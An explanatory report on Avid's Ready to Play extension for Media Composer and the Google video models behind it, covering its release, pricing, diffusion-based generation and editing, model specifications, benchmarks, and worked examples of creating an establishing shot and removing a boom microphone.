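# Avid's Ready to Play: Google's Gemini and Veo video models in Media Composer

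## What Avid released and how it fits into video editing

Ready to Play is an optional extension for Media Composer, the professional video editing program made by the American company Avid. Avid released it on 10 November 2026. Its three functions all use AI models from Google. Create Video generates a new shot from a written description or a still image. Modify Video produces an altered version of an existing shot, for instance with a stray microphone removed. Analyze Video writes descriptions of footage so that people can find it later.

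Creamer (2026), in *Avid Ready to Play AI for Media Composer*, reported that Avid does not charge extra for the extension. However, using the Gemini models requires a Google Cloud billing account, and Google charges the customer for any billable use.

The extension works only with Media Composer Ultimate and Enterprise, the top two of four editions. The other two are Standard and First, which is free. Avid's *media composer comparison*, a page for buyers, describes Standard as the edition for professionals who work independently, Ultimate as the one for editors and journalists who work together, and Enterprise as the one for large broadcast and post-production teams. A freelancer on Standard or a student on First would have to change editions to benefit from the November release.

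### Clips, bins and sequences

Editors use programs such as Media Composer to turn recordings into a finished film. An editor cutting a documentary about a fishing town might start with sixty hours of footage. In Media Composer, each recording appears as a *clip*, which points to a media file on a drive. Clips are kept in *bins*, which are folders inside the project, such as one for the interview with the harbour master and another for the boats. The editor then arranges clips along a timeline to build a *sequence*, which is essentially a list of instructions to play one clip from the twelfth second to the nineteenth, then another clip, and so on. The editor can trim, repeat or remove a clip in the sequence without changing the file on the drive.

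Each clip also has *metadata*, such as a scene number or a note on what the shot shows. Somebody has to watch the footage and write those notes, which editors call *logging*. Documentaries often have more footage than anyone has time to log.

While the harbour master talks, the film will cut away to nets, gulls and boats coming in. These supplementary shots are called *B-roll*. If the crew hasn't filmed the boats yet, the editor puts in a *placeholder*, which is temporary material used until the real shot exists. Danny Hollingsworth of Avid told ProVideo Coalition in April 2026 that a placeholder is normally a storyboard or a black screen with a description of what is going to happen. Editors also commonly use placeholders for shots that depend on visual effects (VFX), which are images that artists make or alter after filming.

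Ready to Play uses these ordinary parts of a project. Create Video and Modify Video each put a new clip in a bin, alongside the clips from the camera. Analyze Video adds text to a clip's metadata.

### Who uses Media Composer

Indiana University's teaching notes, *Avid Media Composer*, describe the program as the oldest and most widely used of its kind in television and film. A ProVideo Coalition writer calls it the backbone of high-end feature film and television editing, and says many freelancers and independent creators see it as a closed tool for large companies.

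Avid's *Celebrating the greatest creators* (2026) reports that 87% of winning productions at the 2026 Academy Awards used Avid products. That figure covers both editing and sound, including Avid's audio program, Pro Tools, so it does not give Media Composer's share. For Media Composer specifically, the same release reports that four of the five nominees for Best Film Editing cut their films on it, including the winner, Andy Jurgensen, for *One Battle After Another*. Eight of the ten Best Picture nominees used Avid products of some kind. These are Avid's counts of its own customers at the very top of the trade, so they don't measure its share of the wider market, but they do show who may now find a button for generated video in the program they already use.

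### The Google models behind it

Google built the AI models, and Avid connected them to the clips, bins and metadata of an editing project. When Avid first announced its work with Google, RedShark News' *Avid taps Google Gemini to add AI tools to Media Composer* compared the decision to Apple's choice of Gemini to power its assistant Siri, and gave the cost and difficulty of building AI as the reason.

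Gemini is Google's family of AI models that take text, images, audio and video as input. These models can write a description of a video clip. Veo is Google's family of models that generate video from text or images. Avid named both at the launch.

In May 2026, Google introduced Gemini Omni, a newer line that follows Veo and can generate and edit video. Thompson (2026), writing for Google in *9 demos of Gemini Omni and Gemini 3.5 in action*, describes it as a model that accepts any mix of images, audio, video and text and lets people edit the result through conversation. The Next Web's *Google launches Gemini Omni Flash, a conversational video-generation model* explains that each instruction builds on the one before, so the characters and the scene carry over from one change to the next.

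### From the April preview to the November release

Avid and Google talked about this work for nearly seven months before customers could install it. In early April, Avid's *Winning in the new media economy* (2026) announced a preview of new Media Composer features at the NAB Show, the broadcasting industry's trade fair in Las Vegas, from 18 to 22 April. On 16 April, Avid and Google Cloud (2026) announced a multi-year partnership to build Gemini and Google's AI platform, Vertex AI, into Media Composer and Content Core, Avid's cloud system for storing and searching media.

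Avid's announcement says Media Composer "now features" a Gemini extension for logging footage and generating B-roll, but the version on the show floor was still a prototype. Hollingsworth called it a tech preview and expected it to change before release. Streaming Media's *NAB 2026* gives an eyewitness account of the demonstration, which began with a young woman in a room. The people at the stand typed prompts that made her cry, greet another person, put her sunglasses up on her head and leave. The reporter found her movements natural and the background very realistic. This is weak evidence of how well the models perform on footage from a real production, because it is one person's impression of a demonstration that the two companies set up. Avid and Google had not yet settled a price or a release date.

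RedShark News asked at the time how deep the first integration would go. It also noted that, among the promised features, AI-written metadata had been a given in the industry for around three years, while B-roll generation still felt "very cutting edge".

In a press release of 27 August, Avid (2026) announced that visitors to IBC, the September trade show in Amsterdam, would see a "new Google Gemini panel" inside Media Composer. RedShark News' *Avid reveals Media Composer 2026.8's full feature set* listed the panel as a preview, separate from the features that would ship on 1 September. On 11 September, the day IBC opened, Avid (2026) and Google Cloud expanded their partnership to include, among other things, a version of Media Composer that runs in a web browser. They also gave more detail about the Gemini panel, which editors would use to generate B-roll, find stock footage, and tag, log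 or translate their media.

Ready to Play followed on 10 November. In *Avid Ready to Play*, Stout calls it the first offering to ship under the expanded collaboration. Avid's launch page does not mention a "Gemini panel", but the overlap in functions strongly suggests that the panel became Ready to Play. The product is somewhat smaller than the panel, since the three functions Avid named in November do not include the stock footage search and translation listed in September, or the transcription Hollingsworth had talked about in April.

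### "Filling timelines"

The November product is further from what Anil Jain, a managing director at Google Cloud, described in a much-quoted sentence in April. He said that an editor could now work with an intelligent agent to create material on the fly and have it handle "the heavy lifting of matching styles and filling timelines". An agent here is software that works through a task of several steps without a person directing each one. An agent that fills a timeline would choose shots and place them in the sequence, which is a large part of what an editor does.

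The sentence is Jain's. In the same announcement, Avid's chief executive, Wellford Dillard, spoke about tools that plug into existing workflows and made no promise as definite as Jain's. But Avid put its name to the announcement, and the main text also describes digital assistants "autonomously managing complex tasks", such as matching visual styles and spotting emotional cues in raw footage.

Ready to Play contains no such agent. Create Video does generate material on the fly, and Analyze Video handles the logging. But generated clips go into a bin, and a person has to put them in the sequence. None of the three functions matches styles across a film without being asked. Avid now talks about agents in connection with other products. At IBC it previewed Avid Assist, which coordinates and governs AI agents, and Ready to Edit, a separate tool that prepares a project before editing starts.

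The smaller product may well be easier for editors to adopt. An editor can ignore a bad clip in a bin and lose only the price of generating it. But if software rearranged the sequence, someone would have to check all of it for changes.

### One use, from installation to review

Extensions let other tools run inside Media Composer. For example, Avid offers an Autodesk extension for reviewing footage as it arrives from the set. Setup is usually simple. Flawless' *Avid Extension*, a guide to a third-party extension, has the user run an installer, restart Media Composer, open a project and pick the extension from a menu. Ready to Play users download and install the extension, then connect an eligible Google account, according to Avid's *What's New* (2026).

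Suppose the editor in the fishing town has no shot of the boats leaving at dawn. The editor first chooses a frame of the empty harbour from a clip or sequence in the project, then selects the Create Video function, which can also work from text alone. The editor writes a prompt, such as "fishing boats heading out at first light, camera on the quay", and picks one of the Google models that the extension supports. The interface shows which model is in use. Google's services process the request, and the result appears in Media Composer as a new clip in a bin.

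The editor then watches the generated clip. The boats may look right, or the harbour wall may have changed shape from the still. The editor can write another prompt, drop the idea, or cut the clip into the sequence by hand like any other. Modify Video works the same way, but it starts from an existing clip and creates a changed copy. Analyze Video produces text, which the extension adds to the clip's metadata without overwriting what is already there. Users can customize the kind of description they get.

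Avid says Ready to Play does not edit a sequence automatically, alter the original media, or run across Media Composer in the background. The last point means that the extension works on the clips an editor has selected, when the editor asks. The claim about original media is easy to believe because Media Composer already treats a modified shot as another file with another clip pointing to it. Creamer and Stout repeat Avid's assurances about sequences and original media but report no test of them.

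The limits also apply only inside the project. Any media that an editor sends through the extension goes to Google for processing. Avid warns that results will vary and that customers should review everything for quality, rights and suitability. In April, Hollingsworth said Avid wanted, "at the very least", to be able to flag generated material as such, but the launch page does not mention a flag.

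### Ready to Play and Ready to Edit

Some coverage confuses Ready to Play with Ready to Edit, another Avid tool. Kurz (2026) describes Ready to Play throughout an article headlined *Avid’s Ready to Edit Brings AI to Media Composer*. Two days later, *Avid Moves Into the AI Age With Its Ready to Play* (gen-ai.news, 2026) reported that Avid had first previewed the same toolset at IBC "under the name Ready to Edit".

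Avid's August press release lists Ready to Edit and Ready to Play, the Gemini panel, as separate items. According to the September release, Ready to Edit syncs, transcribes and organizes material, while the panel generates B-roll and tags footage. In early December 2026, Avid's home page still had an entry for each. The mistaken idea that Ready to Edit was renamed Ready to Play probably comes from a clumsy sentence on Avid's launch page, which introduces Ready to Play as the first capability in a "Ready To" series "we previewed at IBC 2026 with Ready to Edit".

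The gen-ai.news item also wrongly describes Ready to Play as a free add-on for current Media Composer users, without mentioning the two editions it requires or Google's charges.

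## A missing shot filled with generated video

The fishing town film opens in the harbour master's office, but the director now wants it to open outside. That requires an *establishing shot*, a wide view that shows the audience where a scene happens. Nobody filmed one. The crew can go back in three weeks, but the producer wants to see a cut on Friday.

Avid built Create Video for this kind of gap. Its launch page mentions VFX shots still in progress, pickups (shots filmed after the main shoot) and rough ideas that a director wants to see in context before committing. The clip only has to be good enough to edit with and discuss. Using it in the finished film raises separate problems of rights and quality.

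### Starting from words

The editor opens Create Video and types "wide shot of a small fishing harbour at dawn, stone quay, a few boats, grey sky". Suppose the clip that arrives in the bin fits that description but shows hills behind the harbour and a row of red sheds, while the real town is flat and its sheds are white.

So the editor adds detail to the prompt. Google's *Generate and edit videos with Gemini Omni Flash*, a guide for developers, recommends describing the scene, camera movement, lighting and mood. The second prompt asks for flat land, white sheds and a short lighthouse at the end of the quay. The second clip has all of these, but now the quay curves the wrong way and the boats are a type nobody in the town owns. A third prompt might fix the quay and change something else.

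More words do help, but slowly, and the reason lies in how these models make video.

### How the model makes a clip

Veo is a *latent diffusion* model, according to Google's 2025 technical report on Veo 3. Many other video generators work in much the same way.

The first step is compression. An eight-second clip at 24 frames a second has 192 frames. At 720p, each frame is 1,280 by 720 pixels, or 921,600 in all. With three numbers for the colour of each pixel, the clip takes about 531 million numbers, far too many to work on comfortably. So the developers train one neural network to compress a clip into a much smaller grid of numbers, and another, the decoder, to turn the grid back into frames. The space of possible grids is called the *latent space*. If the compressor shrinks width and height eightfold, merges every four frames into one, and keeps sixteen numbers at each point, the clip is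 reduced to about 11 million numbers, a forty-eighth of the original. Some openly published models use ratios like these.

Next, the developers train a network to remove noise. They take the grid *z* of a real clip and mix it with random noise *ε*:

*z_t = a_t · z + b_t · ε*

The step *t* sets the mixture of clip and noise in the grid, from nearly all clip at low values to nearly all noise at high values. The network receives the noisy grid, the value of *t* and a description of the clip, and estimates the noise. Training reduces the squared difference between this estimate and the noise that the developers added. To separate picture from noise well across a huge number of clips, the network has to learn how water moves, how boats sit in it and how a wall looks in low sun.

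To make a new clip, the system starts with a grid of pure noise. The network estimates the noise and the system removes part of it, often repeating this for dozens of steps. Early steps set the broad layout, such as where the water meets the sky, and later steps add details like ropes and ripples. The network works on the whole clip at once, which is a large part of why a boat usually remains the same boat for eight seconds. Finally, the decoder turns the finished grid into frames. Veo 3 generates sound together with the picture, using the same process.

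The prompt steers every step. A language model converts the text into numbers, and the denoising network takes these as a further input, which is what *conditioning* means. Many systems also run the network twice per step, once with the prompt and once without, and exaggerate the difference:

*estimate = e_without + w · (e_with − e_without)*

A larger *w* holds the clip more tightly to the prompt and leaves less variety.

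This accounts for the wrong harbours. Countless harbours fit the editor's prompt, and the random starting noise effectively determines which one appears. In Google's newest Omni model, developers can set a *seed*, a number that determines this noise, so that the same request can produce the same clip again. Releasebot's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform Updates & Release Notes* (2026), which reproduces Google's notices, lists this as a feature of Omni 1.2 Flash. Avid's launch page mentions no seed setting in Create Video.

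Google's developer pages for Veo and Omni specify video lengths and picture sizes, but not the number of denoising steps, the compression ratio, the size of the networks or the footage used in training. It is unclear how far the account above applies to Omni, because Google's guide describes the model's inputs but not how it generates frames.

### Starting from a still

The editor now tries a still image. In a neighbouring clip, the camera operator filmed the quay from the office window for a few seconds before turning to the harbour master. One frame shows the sheds, the lighthouse and three moored boats. The editor gives Create Video that frame and a much shorter prompt: "boats rock gently, gulls cross the frame, camera holds still".

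In a typical image-to-video model, the compressor turns the still into the first part of the clip's latent grid. The network then removes noise from the rest, and its estimates must be consistent with that clean first frame. The sheds come out white because they are white in the still.

A still specifies appearance better than words because it holds more detail about a particular place. "White shed" could describe many sheds, but the frame gives the colour of every pixel of these ones, including the stain under the gutter that the editor wouldn't have thought to mention. The editor can then use the prompt to describe movement, which a single frame can't show.

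But the model has to invent anything the still doesn't show, such as the rest of the town if the camera swings left, or the far side of a boat that turns round. A locked camera and modest movement are therefore safest for a shot that has to match a real place.

The prompt should also state that the still is the opening frame. According to Google's guide, how the Omni model uses an image depends on the prompt. In one of the guide's examples, a drawing of a leaping fish only guides the movement and never appears in the video, whereas the harbour needs to appear.

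Veo on Google Cloud and Omni both let the user choose a last frame as well as a first. If the operator's clip ended on the far side of the quay, the editor could use frames from both ends and have the model generate the camera's path between them. Avid's description of Create Video mentions "a text prompt or still image", so this control may not be available inside Media Composer.

Google Cloud warns that Veo may return an error if a customer's project needs approval to generate people or children, so a request for a shot of a child with a fishing rod on the quay could fail.

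### Veo, Omni or both

The editor chooses one of the models that the extension supports, but Avid's launch page does not list them. The page refers to "supported Gemini models" when it describes Analyze Video, and to "the supported model" elsewhere. It never mentions Veo, though press reports of the launch name both Gemini and Veo.

Which model the press named matters because Google is replacing Veo. CostBench's *All Google Veo Plans & Pricing* (2026), a price tracker, reports that Google listed Veo 3.1 for shutdown on 22 October 2026, with Gemini Omni Flash as its replacement. That date is nineteen days before Avid released Ready to Play, so the press appears to have named a model that no longer existed.

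The date applies to only one of the two ways software makers can access Google's models. They can use the Gemini API, Google's interface for developers, or Google Cloud, whose pages call the service both Vertex AI and Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform.

On the Gemini API, the evidence supports CostBench. Tech Dev Notes' *Gemini Docs* (2026), a log of changes to Google's documentation, recorded on 30 September that the three preview versions of Veo 3.1, which previously had no shutdown date, now had one of 22 October. The revised entries also named Omni 1.1 Flash. Google (2026) did not announce this change in its own changelog between 30 September and 13 October. In June, it had announced there that Veo 2 and Veo 3 would shut down on 30 June, and it pointed developers to Veo 3.1. Developers who followed that advice and stayed on the Gemini API had less than four months before they had to move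 again.

Veo 3.1 is still in service on Google Cloud. Google Cloud's *Veo 3.1* gives a retirement date of "May 4, 2027 or later" for the standard and Fast versions. On 11 November, the day after Avid's launch, Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026) added a safety label for requests to Veo, which suggests the model had not been retired.

Avid does not state which route the extension takes. The partnership Avid (2026) announced in April was to build Vertex AI into Media Composer, which suggests the extension uses Google Cloud. The need for a Google Cloud billing account is weaker evidence, because the Gemini API can bill through one too. So Veo 3.1 could well be among the supported models, and the press reports that name it may still be accurate.

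Omni is changing quickly too. Google released Omni 1.1 Flash for general use on 27 August. According to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes* (2026), version 1.2 followed on 5 November, and Google has redirected requests for 1.1 to 1.2 since 3 December. If Ready to Play uses Omni through the Gemini API, an editor who returns in December to a shot from November will get a different model. The extension shows the name of the model in use, which is worth recording with the prompt.

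### What the models can deliver

The table's Veo figures come from Google Cloud. Those for Omni 1.1 come from Google's guide, its model page *Gemini Omni Flash* and its announcement *Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash lets you build with more control*. Those for Omni 1.2 come from the two Releasebot pages.

| | Veo 3.1 (standard) | Omni 1.1 Flash | Omni 1.2 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of one clip | 4, 6 or 8 seconds | 3 to 10 seconds | Up to 15 seconds |
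| Picture size | 720p, 1080p or 4K | 360p or 720p; 1080p and 4K by upscaling | Up to 4K by upscaling |
| Frames per second | 24 | 24 | Not in the release notes |
| Sound | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Extending a clip | Possible, no total given | 10-second steps, up to 40 seconds | 3- to 10-second steps, up to 30 seconds |

Google Cloud's specification for Veo lists audio as "not supported", but CostBench reports that Veo 3 and later models generate dialogue, effects and background noise. The most likely explanation is that Google Cloud means separate audio files, and that the sound is included in the video file. An editor will probably mute the generated sound anyway and add a recording of real gulls.

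Veo 3.1 also comes in two cheaper versions, Fast and Lite. Fast has a maximum resolution of 1080p. On Google Cloud, Lite accepts only text prompts, so it would not have worked for the second attempt at the harbour. All three versions can return up to four videos for one prompt, but Avid does not mention whether Create Video offers that option.

Clip length is less of a restriction than it looks, because an establishing shot often lasts four or five seconds, and even Veo's eight seconds leave something to trim at either end. A long, slow shot under opening titles is harder, since the editor would have to extend the clip. When Omni 1.1 extends a clip, it can use up to ten seconds of the preceding footage, while Google says its previous models used only the final second. If a boat is hidden behind the lighthouse for the last two seconds of a clip, a model that uses only the final second has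 no footage of the boat to work from and may generate something else coming out on the other side.

Omni 1.1 can make drafts at 360p, which Google says are up to 60% faster than 720p and a third of the cost. Omni 1.2 can then enlarge a clip it has already generated. This would suit editors, who could try six harbour shots cheaply and pay for a better picture only once the director has picked one. Avid's launch page doesn't describe a draft setting.

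### Beside camera footage

Put the generated harbour next to the interview and the differences begin to show, even if the picture itself is convincing.

Resolution is the easiest to misread. A 4K frame, at 3,840 by 2,160 pixels, has nine times as many pixels as a 720p frame. When Omni delivers 4K, it has generated a smaller picture and enlarged it, so the extra detail is an informed guess. This may look fine on a laptop. On a cinema screen, next to camera footage recorded in 4K, I would expect problems to appear first in the stonework and the rigging.

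Colour is harder to judge by eye. Professional cameras commonly record 10 or 12 bits for each colour channel, which means 1,024 or 4,096 levels from dark to light. Ordinary web video has 8 bits, or 256 levels. Google Cloud specifies that Veo delivers an MP4 file but doesn't give its colour depth or data rate. If the file has only 8 bits per channel, the dawn sky may look smooth at first but break into visible bands when a colourist brightens it.

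Compression causes similar trouble. MP4 files usually save space by discarding fine detail and storing many frames only as changes from their neighbours. In April, Streaming Media reported that Avid had not yet announced output formats or resolution, though the tool supported DNx, Avid's editing format. Converting an MP4 to DNx makes it easier for Media Composer to play but can't restore the detail lost in compression.

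Veo and Omni 1.1 produce video at 24 frames a second, the usual rate for cinema, but European television runs at 25. Played at 25, an eight-second clip of 192 frames lasts 7.68 seconds, and everything in it moves about 4% faster. The change is hard to notice in a shot of a harbour at dawn, but easier to notice when people are walking or talking. The picture is also limited to 16:9 or 9:16, so an editor working on a film in a wider format has to crop the top and bottom of the clip.

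Continuity between shots is the most serious problem. Suppose Friday's screening goes well and the director asks for a second view, looking back from the end of the quay. A diffusion model starts each request from fresh noise and keeps no plan of the town between requests, so the lighthouse may come out a storey taller. Reference images help. Omni 1.2 accepts up to six, and Google says the new version keeps characters and subjects more consistent. But if a reference image shows only the front of the lighthouse, the model still has to invent the back, whereas a camera operator could have walked round and filmed it.

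### How many attempts it takes

Avid's launch page gives no success rate for Create Video, which makes it hard to plan a day's work around it.

Google DeepMind, which develops these models and has an interest in promoting them, says that Omni Flash "delivers exceptional results" in turning text and images into video. Comparisons between video models tend to use fixed sets of prompts, such as the 1,003 in Meta's MovieGenBench or the 355 image-and-text pairs in the image-to-video part of the VBench benchmark. Omni Flash tied for first place on the VBench set with Kling and Grok-Imagine-Video. This suggests a strong model, but such tests use short clips in isolation and don't check whether the light in a generated clip matches the camera shots before and after it.

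The demonstration at the NAB Show in April is also a poor guide to reliability, because Streaming Media's reporter didn't say how many attempts were made or how many failed. Avid's staff said at the show that the length of a generated clip depends on the user's type of Google account.

The best-known numbers come from a very different project, *Hell Grind*, a 95-minute action fantasy that Higgsfield made on its own AI video platform. Screen International reports Higgsfield's figures of 16,181 video generations for the 253 finished shots in the first 25 minutes, or about 64 generations per shot. The same figures appear in Woman.ph's *Trailer Launched For History-Making AI Feature Film, Hell Grind*, which appears to be the company's press text, so both reports rely on Higgsfield's own count. A company that sells AI video has no obvious reason to exaggerate how many attempts it needs, although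 the press text does present the ratio as a sign of careful work.

Creative Bloq's *The future is one person making a whole film*, an interview with the director, adds that each prompt produced about 15 seconds of footage. If that holds for all 16,181 generations, the team made around 67 hours of video for 25 minutes of film. The finished shots last just under six seconds on average, so even the successful generations lost more than half their length in the edit. Prompts often ran to about 3,000 words.

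Computing accounted for $400,000 of the film's total cost of less than $500,000, according to the press text. Higgsfield's chief executive, Alex Mashrabov, told Screen International that a comparable conventional film could cost around $50 million.

*Hell Grind* is an imperfect comparison for Ready to Play. Higgsfield used Seedance 2.0, which is not a Google model, and its own models. Its platform also hosts Google's Veo 3, but the press text does not list Veo among the models used for the film. The other 63 generations were not all failures, since a director may ask for several good versions and keep one. *Hell Grind* also had to keep the same characters recognisable through hundreds of shots, in material meant for an audience.

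The harbour shot is a far easier job because it has no characters, starts from a real frame, and is only needed until the crew goes back. An editor who needs one wide shot for Friday can stop at the first clip that nobody in the room objects to. If the director then wants six matching views of the town, the editor's position becomes much more like Higgsfield's.

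## An unwanted microphone removed from a shot

Halfway through his interview, the harbour master describes the night his brother's boat did not come back. As he speaks, the boom microphone, which the sound recordist holds on a long pole just outside the frame, dips into the picture. For two seconds its grey foam cover is visible near the top of the shot, in front of a window overlooking the quay.

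Avid illustrated Modify Video with the same accident. Creamer reported Avid's announcement that editors could remove a boom microphone with a text prompt, "potentially avoiding a reshoot".

### The repair by hand

An editor would normally try simple fixes first, such as cutting away to B-roll for two seconds while the voice continues, or enlarging the picture slightly so that the microphone falls outside the frame. Suppose neither works here, because the director wants to stay on the man's face and the microphone hangs too close to his cap to crop out.

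The shot then goes to a compositor, an artist who combines parts of different images into one. The compositor draws an outline around the microphone and adjusts it as the microphone moves, a job called *rotoscoping*. Two seconds at 24 frames a second is 48 frames. Software can fill in the outlines between those the compositor draws, but someone still has to check each one. The result is a *matte*, a greyscale image with the value 1 where the microphone is, 0 where it isn't, and a value in between along its blurred edges.

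The camera was on the operator's shoulder, so the window drifts around the frame. Tracking software follows fixed points, such as the corners of the window, and calculates how the picture moved. For a flat surface like a wall, a single 3 × 3 matrix per frame gives the new position of every point.

The compositor also needs background to fill the gap. The wall and window were visible a second before the microphone came in, so an earlier frame can supply a *clean plate*, a picture of the background without the object. The software moves and warps a patch from this plate to follow the camera. The quay outside is further away than the window frame and shifts by a different amount, so it needs its own patch. If a gull crossed behind the microphone, the compositor has to rebuild the part of the gull that was hidden.

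A patch from a single frame also has frozen grain, the fine speckle that changes from frame to frame in camera footage, and it can look like a sticker on the picture. The compositor removes the old grain, adds new grain that moves, and matches the brightness and focus. The software then combines the two images:

*result = α · patch + (1 − α) · source*

Here *α* is the value of the matte. Where it is 0, the result equals the source exactly. The harbour master's face lies outside the matte, so the repair does not change it.

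### The repair from a written instruction

In Modify Video, the editor selects the clip and types what should change. Short instructions work best because detailed prompts can cause unintended changes. To remove a phone from someone's hand, Google's developer guide recommends "Make the phone invisible. Keep everything else the same." rather than a longer prompt that describes the empty hand. The harbour editor might write "Make the microphone and its shadow invisible. Keep everything else the same."

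A common way to build such an editing model is to extend the video generator described earlier. The system compresses the source clip into a latent grid and gives this grid to the denoising network at every step, along with the noisy grid and the instruction. The network trains on many examples, each containing a source clip, an instruction and the edited result. It learns to produce a grid that matches the result, which usually means copying most of the source and changing one part.

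Good training sets are hard to make because film crews don't shoot otherwise identical takes with and without the microphone. *Goku* (2026) introduces a dataset of about a million editing examples. It reports that earlier datasets often have static scenes, edits that don't match their instructions and poor picture quality, and that training models on the new data gave better results.

The decoder generates every pixel of the new clip, including the face, the cap and the far wall, so even the copied parts are estimates, and nothing guarantees that they match the original. Runware's *Gemini Omni Flash 1.1*, a guide from a company that sells access to the model, calls an edit "a re-render, not a filter". Runware tried two prompts for turning an office wall green. The short one changed only the wall, but the long one also described the existing desk, mug and daylight, and those changed too. This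 is one vendor's demonstration on one clip, but it agrees with Google's advice.

Other methods confine the change to a masked area. The user or a second program marks the region to fill, with a mask *m* that is 1 inside it and 0 outside. At each denoising step, the system overwrites everything outside the mask with the source clip at the same noise level:

*z_t ← m · z_t + (1 − m) · (a_t · z_source + b_t · ε)*

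When the new frames are ready, the software can paste the original pixels back outside the mask, as the compositor did, so the face cannot change. But any shadow of the microphone outside the mask also stays on the wall. A model that works on the whole frame can remove both the microphone and its shadow.

Avid describes text prompts for Modify Video and doesn't mention a mask. Google offers separate modes for inserting and removing things in Flow, its own video tool. The harbour editor can still add a mask afterwards by placing the modified clip above the original in the sequence and drawing a matte so that the modified clip shows only in the area around the microphone. This works if the two pictures line up, but if the generated window frame sits two pixels lower than the real one, the join will show.

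### Which model, and how much footage

Google Cloud's *Edit videos* gives instructions for Gemini Omni Flash, which makes some version of Omni the likeliest model behind Modify Video.

Google limits the clip to ten seconds for Omni 1.1. In *Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash*, Nangia (2026) announced editing of up to 15 seconds for version 1.2, which Google released five days before Ready to Play. The harbour master's answer may run for a minute, so the editor would have to send a short piece of it, ideally one that runs from one cut to the next. If the modified clip starts in the middle of a shot, the picture switches from camera pixels to generated ones while the audience is looking at the same face, and even a small difference in sharpness shows as a jump.

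Omni reaches its higher resolutions by enlarging smaller video, so using it to remove a microphone from one part of an interview filmed in 4K loses real detail across the whole frame.

Google Cloud accepts MP4, QuickTime and five other file types, but not MXF, the format in which Media Composer usually stores its media. The extension presumably converts each clip before sending it, which may reduce the quality before the model processes it. Runware, for example, limits source files for its own service to 32 megabytes. For a ten-second clip, that allows about 26 megabits a second, while a common Avid editing format for high-definition video uses about 175. Avid's launch page doesn't give a size limit or a clip length.

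The editor's location may matter more than any of this. Google's guide to Omni 1.1 states that users in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom cannot currently edit uploaded videos, which would include camera footage of a harbour master. They can edit only videos that the model generated. The guide covers the Gemini API, and Google Cloud's editing instructions don't mention the restriction, so Ready to Play may avoid it if it uses Google Cloud. Avid's launch page doesn't mention the restriction either. Editors in these places should test the function before promising a repaired shot.

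### What researchers measure

Benchmarks for this kind of editing increasingly score the requested change and the preservation of everything else separately. A model that returned the source clip untouched would get a perfect preservation score without removing the microphone. A model could also leave a clean window but slightly change the man in front of it. An average of the two scores would hide either failure.

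*IVEBench* (2025) tests 35 kinds of edit on 600 source videos of 32 to 1,024 frames. It scores video quality, how well the edit follows the instruction, and fidelity to the source. *InstructX* (2025) has a smaller test of 140 edits across eight tasks, including removal. Its clips are 720p and last 3 to 10 seconds, close to what an editor could send to Omni.

The test in *Aurora* (2026) comes closest to the microphone problem. It has 150 cases in five types, including removal, and accounts for an object's physical effects on its surroundings. Models commonly swap the unwanted object for a different one, such as a lamp where the microphone was. When this happens, the score for following the instruction can't rise above 1. Without that rule, a convincing replacement might be scored as a clean removal. However, all the source videos come from a stock library, and such footage seldom includes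 a man telling a story to camera in a badly lit room.

The scoring also has gaps. *In-Context Learning with Unpaired Clips for Instruction-based Video Editing* (2025) uses an AI model to rate preservation from 1 to 5, but that model sees only a few pairs of frames from the two clips. It could detect a wall of the wrong colour, but not flicker between neighbouring frames or lips that no longer match the words.

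*VEFX-Bench* (2026) points out that standard automatic measures such as SSIM, which compares the local structure of two images, do not directly measure unintended edits. An average over the whole frame can hide such an edit. In a 720p frame, a mouth 60 pixels wide and 30 high covers 1,800 of 921,600 pixels, or about 0.2%, so the model could redraw it completely and barely change the average. *VEFX-Bench* instead has human annotators label different aspects of quality separately.

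The evidence for Omni itself is thinner. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card* (2026) contains no editing scores and says they will come with the release to developers. It lists complex motion, accurate text and complete consistency through edits as remaining difficulties. The card describes the first version, from May. According to Oberoi (2026), in *Google announces Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash*, Google promises that the newest version preserves whatever the user doesn't want changed. TrustList's software directory entry, *Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash*, reports finding no independent test of that version.

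### Checking the result

The editor should compare the modified clip with the original at full size by stacking them in the sequence and switching the upper track on and off. A single viewing at normal speed is not enough, because viewers look at where the microphone was and miss changes elsewhere in the frame.

- The face needs the closest look, especially the eyes, teeth and skin. A model may smooth an old man's wrinkles or change the direction of his glance, and his family would notice.
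- Lip movement has to fit the original sound, so the editor should mute any audio in the modified clip and play the interview recording against it. Consonants such as *b*, *m* and *p*, which close the lips, make errors easiest to see.
- Any text in the shot may have changed. A tide table on the wall or a boat's registration number is a fact in a documentary, and a plausible wrong number is worse than a blur.
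- Edges near the repair can wobble or go soft, particularly the brim of the cap and the bars of the window.
- Flicker shows up best on plain surfaces. The editor can loop the clip and watch the wall.
- Frame count matters when the project runs at 25 frames a second, since Omni returns 24. Ten seconds of interview would come back as 240 frames instead of 250, and the picture would finish 0.4 seconds before the sound.
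- Colour needs measuring as well as looking at, with the program's video scopes, which plot brightness and colour as graphs. Many cameras record a flat, greyish picture for a colourist to adjust later, and a model may return something more contrasty.

If a check fails, the next attempt should start from the original camera clip. Runware warns that small changes build up when users feed one edited clip into the next edit. If the editor also wants to remove a cable on the floor, that should be a separate edit of the original, so that each repair is only one generation away from it.

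### Whether it avoids a reshoot

A boom microphone in the shot rarely forces a reshoot, because the production can crop the picture, cut away, use another take or pay for a repair by hand. Modify Video is mostly an alternative to these fixes, though Avid's claim is cautious and could be true of some shots.

Only the hard shots might need filming again. If the microphone had crossed the harbour master's mouth as he spoke, no clean plate would help, and a compositor might need days. The model would have to invent part of his mouth mid-sentence. It may do so convincingly, but the result would be a guess at how a real man looked while he described his brother's death. A documentary maker has good reason to refuse it even if nobody could tell, apart from any duty to disclose the change.

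So the function is most likely to save a reshoot when the shot is simple and the team has no compositor and can't afford to hire one. An example is a regional broadcaster that needs to remove a microphone from a shot of a plain wall for a programme due that evening.

Google calls Omni 1.1 "production-ready for professional use", while Avid presents Modify Video mainly as a way to explore an idea, make a placeholder or explain a continuity problem to a director or VFX partner. The evidence fits Avid's description better.

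A clip for a VFX team only has to show what to remove and roughly how the shot should look without it. It can be soft, slightly off in colour and have mistakes in the tide table, because the compositor will work from the camera file. The director may also see the clean version and decide to use another shot anyway, in which case no repair is needed. Even if the preview looks clean, the hand repair may be expensive, because the model may have invented a background that the compositor has to find or build.

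A clip for delivery has to look convincing on a large screen beside original shots of the same man, even after a colourist has adjusted all of them. That is difficult for a close-up with a 720p master.

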